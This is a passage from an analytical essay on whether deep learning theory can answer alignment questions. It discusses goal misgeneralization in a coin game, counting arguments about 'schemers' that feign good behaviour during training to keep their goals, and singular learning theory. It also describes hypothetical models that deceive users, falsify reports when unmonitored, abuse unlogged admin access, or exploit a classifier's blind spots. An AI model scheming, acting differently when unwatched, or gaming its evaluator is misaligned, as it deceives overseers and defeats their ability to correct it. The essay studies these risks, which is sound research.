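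ARC lacks most academic incentives, yet little of its work has transferred to alignment practice, which counts against incentives as the main cause. But ARC is only one group, and it works on an unusually difficult problem. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten full-time staff work on the approach. A critic of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* wanted a less ambitious, more collaborative version of the agenda that would test and improve the assumptions behind existing interpretability work. An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far. A group with those aims might have influenced practice sooner.

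ARC once had both a theory team and a team that tested models for dangerous capabilities, which became METR in 2023. The two teams shared the same concern for safety, but METR's work reached developers quickly, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since let it investigate their systems. METR could start by giving existing models tasks to do, whereas ARC's theorists first had to invent a new kind of mathematics. The difficulty of the theorists' problem seems to explain the difference better than motivation does.

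Incentives may still influence which theories people develop. A better rule for learning rates saves a company money on every large training run, and engineers can see the benefit in the loss. Greg Yang, the main theorist behind μP, went on to co-found the AI company xAI. A theory that prevents a rare disaster produces no such visible gain. This could help explain why theory has influenced alignment even less than it has influenced the rest of deep learning, although Yang's career is only one example.

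### Paying theorists to work on alignment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to attract outside researchers to alignment. Its agenda includes learning theory and computational complexity as well as experiments. The project's backers include Anthropic and OpenAI, and by February 2026 it had about £27 million and had selected its first 60 projects. Grants can be up to £1 million, and some include computing power. The funded projects have not visibly affected developers, but they are too new for that to mean much.

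The Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which also began in 2025, funds academics to develop the science of how networks learn. Safety is not its main purpose. Its director, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, co-wrote a paper that derives scaling exponents from the statistics of text. Theorists need to make more predictions of this kind, though the paper might well have appeared without the collaboration.

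Both programmes make it easier for theorists to choose important problems over publishable ones, but neither gives them a frontier training run to study. The agreement between Goodfire and OpenAI comes closer, since Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training. A theorist on such a team could write down a forecast at the start of a run and compare it with the finished model.

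## Are safety questions posed at a level theory cannot reach?

A theorist who could watch a frontier model train might forecast its loss, the curvature of the loss around its final weights, or its average error on new text. A safety team wants to know whether the model deceives people and what it would do if someone gave it control of a company's servers. If no calculation leads from losses and error rates to answers about deception, better incentives and better access would do little for alignment practice. The gap is real, and much of it comes from one missing quantity, which is how strongly training favors each of the many solutions that fit its data equally well.

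### Physics, biology and psychology

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full account of any system that processes information needs three levels: what the system computes and why, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. His example was a cash register, which totals prices by adding digits from right to left and carrying, and may be built from gears or transistors. An engineer could study the gears in detail without learning that the machine adds.

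Simon and colleagues see a rough match between Marr's levels and their own division of the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology.

| Marr's level | Cash register | Study of neural networks | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical parts | Gears or transistors | Physics (learning mechanics) | How low will the loss get? |
| Procedure | Adding digits and carrying | Biology (interpretability) | Which circuit recognizes a test? |
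| What it computes | The total price | Psychology (capabilities, personality, goals) | Will the model deceive its user? |

They accept that learning mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". They point out that functions that mean something to people are hard to write down, and invite doubters to try writing a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels. Deception is even harder to write as a formula, because it depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to make someone else believe. They hope interpretability will connect the low-level theory to semantic meaning.

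This mismatch of levels is a bigger obstacle in alignment than in the rest of deep learning. Lower loss has generally gone with better performance on many tasks, so predicting the loss is useful to engineers who build capable models. Lower loss has no similar link to honesty, since a model that predicts text better can also imitate liars better.

Theory could still influence safety work even if it can't answer safety questions directly. Simon and colleagues point out that knowledge of electromagnetism led to optical and radiological tools used in many applied fields. A doctor can use an X-ray machine without a physical theory of tuberculosis, and a safety team could use a tool from learning mechanics in the same way.

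### What 30,000 clean tests establish

Testing is the obvious way to answer a psychological question without any theory. Suppose a team gives a model 30,000 tests and it deceives nobody. If the true rate of deception is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^30,000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0001, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Even a rate that low could produce many cases over a large number of uses.

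| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the rate | Possible failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To bring the limit down to one failure, the team would need three times as many tests as there will be uses.

The table's figures also depend on the tests being a random sample of the uses. Suppose that one use in 100,000 gives the model administrator access with no logging, and nobody on the team thought to test for that. A clean record could not rule out that the model abuses this access every time, which would be 10,000 times in a billion uses. Even 30,000 randomly chosen real uses would have only a 26% chance of including such a case.

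Like tests, generalization bounds only cover a model's average error on data from one source, so they can't show how it will behave in situations the tests left out. For that, a team needs evidence about how the model works inside or about which behaviours its training favours.

### Equal loss, opposite goals

Training data alone may not determine which goal a model learns, as an experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes the experiment, in which a program was trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right, and did not go after the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem.

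A model with two weights reproduces both results. Let 1 stand for right and −1 for left, let k be the direction of the coin, and let the player move by

c·k + r

The weight c measures how much the player follows the coin, and r measures how much it runs right regardless of where the coin is. The correct move is always k. If the coin is always on the right, the squared error is (c + r − 1)², so a pure coin-seeker (c = 1, r = 0) and a pure right-runner (c = 0, r = 1) both have zero loss. The loss also has the same curvature at both points. But when the coin is on the left, the coin-seeker moves left and the right-runner moves right.

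Loss and curvature do not distinguish these players, but analyzing the training process can show which one to expect. Starting from c = r = 0, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at ½ each. This player stands still when the coin is on the left. If the coin is small on the screen and its signal is only a third as strong, training produces a player for which the coin contributes 0.1 to the move and the habit of running right contributes 0.9. With the coin on the left, that player moves right with a strength of 0.8.

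Now put the coin on the left in 2% of training levels, with its signal back at full strength. The loss becomes

0.98(c + r − 1)² + 0.02(c − r − 1)²

and only the pure coin-seeker brings it to zero. The rare levels pull 49 times more weakly than the common ones, so training takes longer, but it has only one place to end up.

In this example, a low-level theory does predict a goal from the strength of two signals and the share of unusual levels. This works because someone has already named the two things the player might care about, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

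Larger networks are underdetermined in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks that differ only in their random seed can score equally well on ordinary tests but perform differently on harder ones. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) attributes such differences to the algorithms the networks have learned, and concludes that standard tests cannot give assurance about a widely used system.

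### Counting schemers

One well-known argument about alignment tries to predict a trained model's goals by counting the possible ones. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To collect them sincerely, it must value gold coins, something very closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, and collect coins so that its developers don't change its goals. Many more goals are compatible with scheming than with sincerity, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

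The reasoning resembles classical learning theory, in which having many functions that fit the data is a reason to fear that training will find a bad one. Carlsmith calls this version the strict counting argument and doubts it, because it treats every model that earns a high reward as equally likely. For example, Bob may eat Mexican food because he likes it better, even if his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure (a rule for how much weight each part of the space gets) rather than a literal count.

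A large majority of schemer-like goals could also matter less than it seems. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that majority, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But the halving only removes schemers if something in training works against them, since a perfect schemer earns the same reward as a sincere model. Carlsmith thinks training might work against them because a schemer has to spend effort working out when to pretend.

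Carlsmith is persuaded by a weaker, "hazy" version of the counting argument, though he admits it is unprincipled. He reasons that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods.

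Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Many more functions fail on new data than succeed on it, so by the same logic a network should almost always memorize its training examples and fail to generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function chosen at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would get each remaining problem right about once in 19,999 tries. Its chance of scoring above 50% is too small for ordinary software to compute, yet the trained network generalized.

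Networks can fit their training data and fail everywhere else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some that do by rewarding failure on a separate set of examples. These fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Many were close in parameter space to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. Counting these bad solutions would not have predicted that ordinary training would avoid them all.

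Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments give no evidence for scheming, and they put the probability of it arising spontaneously at 0.1% or less. Their parody refutes the strict counting argument as they state it, but it shows only that training strongly favours some functions over others. It does not show that training disfavours schemers, which, unlike networks that memorize, do well on new examples similar to the training data.

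### The quantity nobody has

Several commenters on the essay objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings, because training moves through these and many more settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Suppose a network's parameters are 20 on–off switches. A function that depends on 5 of them leaves the other 15 free, so 2^15 = 32,768 settings produce it. If a function depends on 15, only 2^5 = 32 settings produce it. Counting settings therefore gives a reason to expect that networks will often generalize, but someone who accepts this can still worry about scheming.

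The disagreement is easier to see in a formula:

odds of a schemer = (schemers ÷ non-schemers) × (average weight of a schemer ÷ average weight of a non-schemer)

The odds that training produces a schemer rather than a sincere model depend on how many solutions of each kind exist and on each solution's weight, meaning how likely training is to end at that one. Carlsmith's invented ratio of 2^100 schemers to each sincere model covers only the number of solutions. Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a solution halves its weight. If a schemer takes 100 more bits than a sincere model, the two factors cancel and the odds are even. Nobody can estimate this difference to within ten bits, yet at 90 extra bits schemers are about a thousand times likelier than sincere models, and at 110 they are about a thousand times less likely.

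Both sides offer guesses about whether training favours schemers. Belrose and Pope note that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when a subtle cue shows it is no longer in a sandbox. Carlsmith also suspects that the extra reasoning a schemer must do outweighs any advantage it has from a simpler goal. One commenter answers that a powerful AI will be capable of long-term planning and deception anyway, so the extra reasoning should not count against schemers in particular. A theory of training could settle the matter by calculating how much each consideration counts, but alignment researchers had to argue without one.

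A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is picked at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random from the whole disk. The probability is undefined without a procedure for picking the chord, and for an AI's goals that procedure is training.

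A commenter replied that we do not need to know the procedure exactly, because friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any procedure not deliberately designed to favour them. The post's author answered that only a very small fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution often gives animals legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train AI. This seems fair, since a count is a reason to investigate but a poor basis for a number like 25% or 0.1%.

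### Singular learning theory's answer

Singular learning theory is the most developed attempt to supply the missing weights. Its central formula covers a model that learns from n examples by Bayesian inference. For the region of parameter space around a solution u,

−log(weight of u) ≈ n·L(u) + λ(u)·log n

where L is the loss per example and λ is the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from the beginning of this report. Physicists call the left-hand side a free energy, and lower values mean more weight. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy wins in the end, but a simple solution can be ahead for a long time.

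Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to a simple, misaligned solution competing with a complex, aligned one. As an invented example, suppose the misaligned solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its λ is 10 lower.

| Examples (n) | Accuracy advantage of the aligned solution (0.01 × n) | Simplicity advantage of the misaligned one (10 × log n) | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Misaligned |
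| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 115 | Aligned |

With too little data, developers could therefore get a simplified version of what they wanted even if they had specified it perfectly. The danger is greatest when the two solutions differ only in rare cases, because the loss gap is then tiny. Shrinking the gap from 0.01 to 0.0001 moves the crossover from about 9,000 examples to 1.4 million. With no gap, more data only increases the simpler solution's advantage.

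The formula is part of a larger claim that patterns in the data shape the geometry of the loss, which shapes the course of training and, through it, the algorithms the model learns. Those algorithms determine how the model behaves in new situations. If researchers could follow this chain in both directions, they could infer a model's algorithms from the geometry around its weights and choose training data that would produce the algorithms they want.

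Experiments support some steps in this argument. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a study by Carroll and colleagues of transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. Such a model can learn a general method or memorize the particular rules that occur in its training data. During training, the models first approached the general solution, which had a lower estimated λ, and later settled on the memorized one, which had a higher λ. The formula predicts this order if later training steps act like more data. In this case the simpler solution was also the one that worked on unfamiliar problems, so a simpler solution isn't always more dangerous.

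Small language models also learned in order of complexity. They first learned pairs of neighbouring tokens, then longer sequences, and only then how to continue repeated patterns and match nested brackets. The models in these studies had about 3 million parameters, roughly 100,000 times fewer than a model with hundreds of billions, and the studies did not look for deception.

### Is Bayesian learning close enough?

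The sharpest criticism of singular learning theory appears in the discussion of LawrenceC's second post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The most basic objection is that real networks learn by gradient descent, not by Bayesian inference. A defender of the theory agreed that it does not explain why gradient descent generalizes, but wrote that it gives a framework in which very large models need not generalize badly, which would have spared theorists years of confusion. They also expected Bayesian weights to shape the paths gradient descent takes to a significant degree, but conceded that this work has yet to be done.

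Another commenter noted that the theory shows only that networks strongly favour some solutions, not why those solutions are good. For alignment this is the more serious gap, because λ is a single number measuring complexity, and a low value does not indicate whether the simple solution is honest.

A more technical dispute is about the formula's approximation, which keeps only the two terms that dominate when n is large. A critic pointed out that the largest networks instead have few examples for each parameter, and guessed that they start to generalize before those terms dominate. In the table above, simplicity gives an advantage of 69 at 1,000 examples. If the dropped terms differed by 0.001 for each parameter in a model with a million parameters, the total difference would be 1,000, enough to decide the outcome. The defender replied that physicists and statisticians routinely use such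 approximations successfully, that examples in Watanabe's textbooks show the predicted effects at moderate n, and that only experiments can establish where the formula holds. The critic thought theorists could also check by calculation, and suspected that the methods for estimating λ in real networks may not measure it accurately.

The coin game gives the critic some support. Every player with c + r = 1 has the same loss and the same λ, ½, so the formula's two leading terms are identical for the coin-seeker and the right-runner. Anything that makes one more likely than the other, such as the size of the starting weights or the strength of the coin's signal, is in the terms that the formula drops. Two opposite goals can therefore have the same value on the theory's main measure of complexity, although this model is deliberately simple, and in deeper networks λ does differ between solutions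 that fit equally well.

Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty because the standard results assume independent examples, and the model's own actions help produce its data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting from work on Bayesian statistics for dependent data. They also make Hoogland's argument, drawn from the history of steam power, that experiments alone will eventually not be enough. That argument is a reason to want a theory, but it does not favour singular learning theory over any other.

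### A theory of data

The commenter on *Quick Paper Review* who called for a theory of data would look for the missing weights in the data. In the coin game, the player's goal depended on how often the coin appeared on the left and how strong its signal was, which are both facts about the data. Alignment methods also work mostly by changing what a model trains on, so a theory of data may be closer to what safety teams control than a theory of gradient descent.

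Simon and colleagues report evidence that data matter more than network design. Image generators with quite different architectures produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. If different networks converge because their data share the same structure, one theory of that structure would cover many models. However, a 2026 study found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Two networks can also agree on nearly every input and still differ in the rare cases that matter for safety.

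A useful theory would need to identify the few statistics of a dataset that determine what a model learns. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated scaling exponents from two such statistics of text, but these predict loss, and the statistics relevant to alignment are harder to define. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that human text contains deep patterns that developers do not want a model to adopt, such as the idea that gaining resources and influence helps with almost any goal. They treat this as an empirical claim about which patterns networks consistently learn. To test it, researchers would have to measure how strongly a dataset contains the pattern and then predict how often a model trained on that dataset seeks power.

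Simon and colleagues answer that we need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it. The coin game supports this, because the same data produced different players depending on the strength of the signals inside the network and its starting weights.

### Asking the question differently

Perhaps safety teams should restate their questions in terms that theory can address, as Belrose and Pope propose for goals. They think a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal, but that the model has no true goal hidden inside it. Questions about a model's goals then become questions about the behaviour shown in its training data.

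Belrose and Pope support this with an imaginary hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans to choose from, they expect it to find ones that exploit the classifier's blind spots, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than ruthless ways to avoid being sued, so the objective inside the system would be a poor guide to what the system does.

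This is a useful warning against reading too much into the word "objective", but it leaves most of the safety question open. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data can illustrate contradictory patterns, and that nobody knows which will dominate in unfamiliar situations. That is the question a safety team is asking when it worries about how a model would use power.

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* recommends assuming that future AIs will be neural networks, as a middle course between a stronger assumption and a weaker one. The stronger assumption is that future AI will resemble today's chatbots, which makes research easy, but the results may not last. Researchers in the field called agent foundations have often assumed only that future AI will be some kind of agent. Results based on that assumption would last, but very little can be proved from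 it.

Its best example concerns the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when a model's abilities suddenly improve and its good behaviour fails to keep up. One hypothesis holds that networks learn many small skills, starting with the most useful. If so, a network would learn a small core of general intelligence early because it would be so useful, and a sudden leap late in training would be unlikely. This argument applies a theory of how networks learn to a question that safety researchers ask. It is fragile, however, because the hypothesis is unproven, as the essay says, and because a skill that reduces the loss only slightly could still be dangerous. A commenter added that alignment would also have to survive once AIs design successors that do not learn by gradient descent.

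Some questions about deception can be answered with numbers. Suppose a team asks how often a model will falsify a report when it believes nobody is watching, but can train it only on prompts that mention monitoring. If fine-tuning stays close to the lazy regime, the neural tangent kernel measures how much of each change carries over from monitored prompts to unmonitored ones. Suppose the model initially falsifies half of its reports in both settings, and training reduces this to 1% under monitoring. If 90% of the change in log-odds carries over, the rate without monitoring falls to about 1.6%. If only 10% carries over, it is still about 39%. Monitored tests give the same result in both cases, but the team could use the kernel to tell them apart.

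The calculation is approximate, and it depends on the team having thought of monitoring as the cue that matters. A model might instead respond to the date, the customer's name or the value of the account. Once someone lists these situations, theory could estimate how far honesty carries over to each, but making the list requires interpretability or a person who can imagine what might change the model's behavior.
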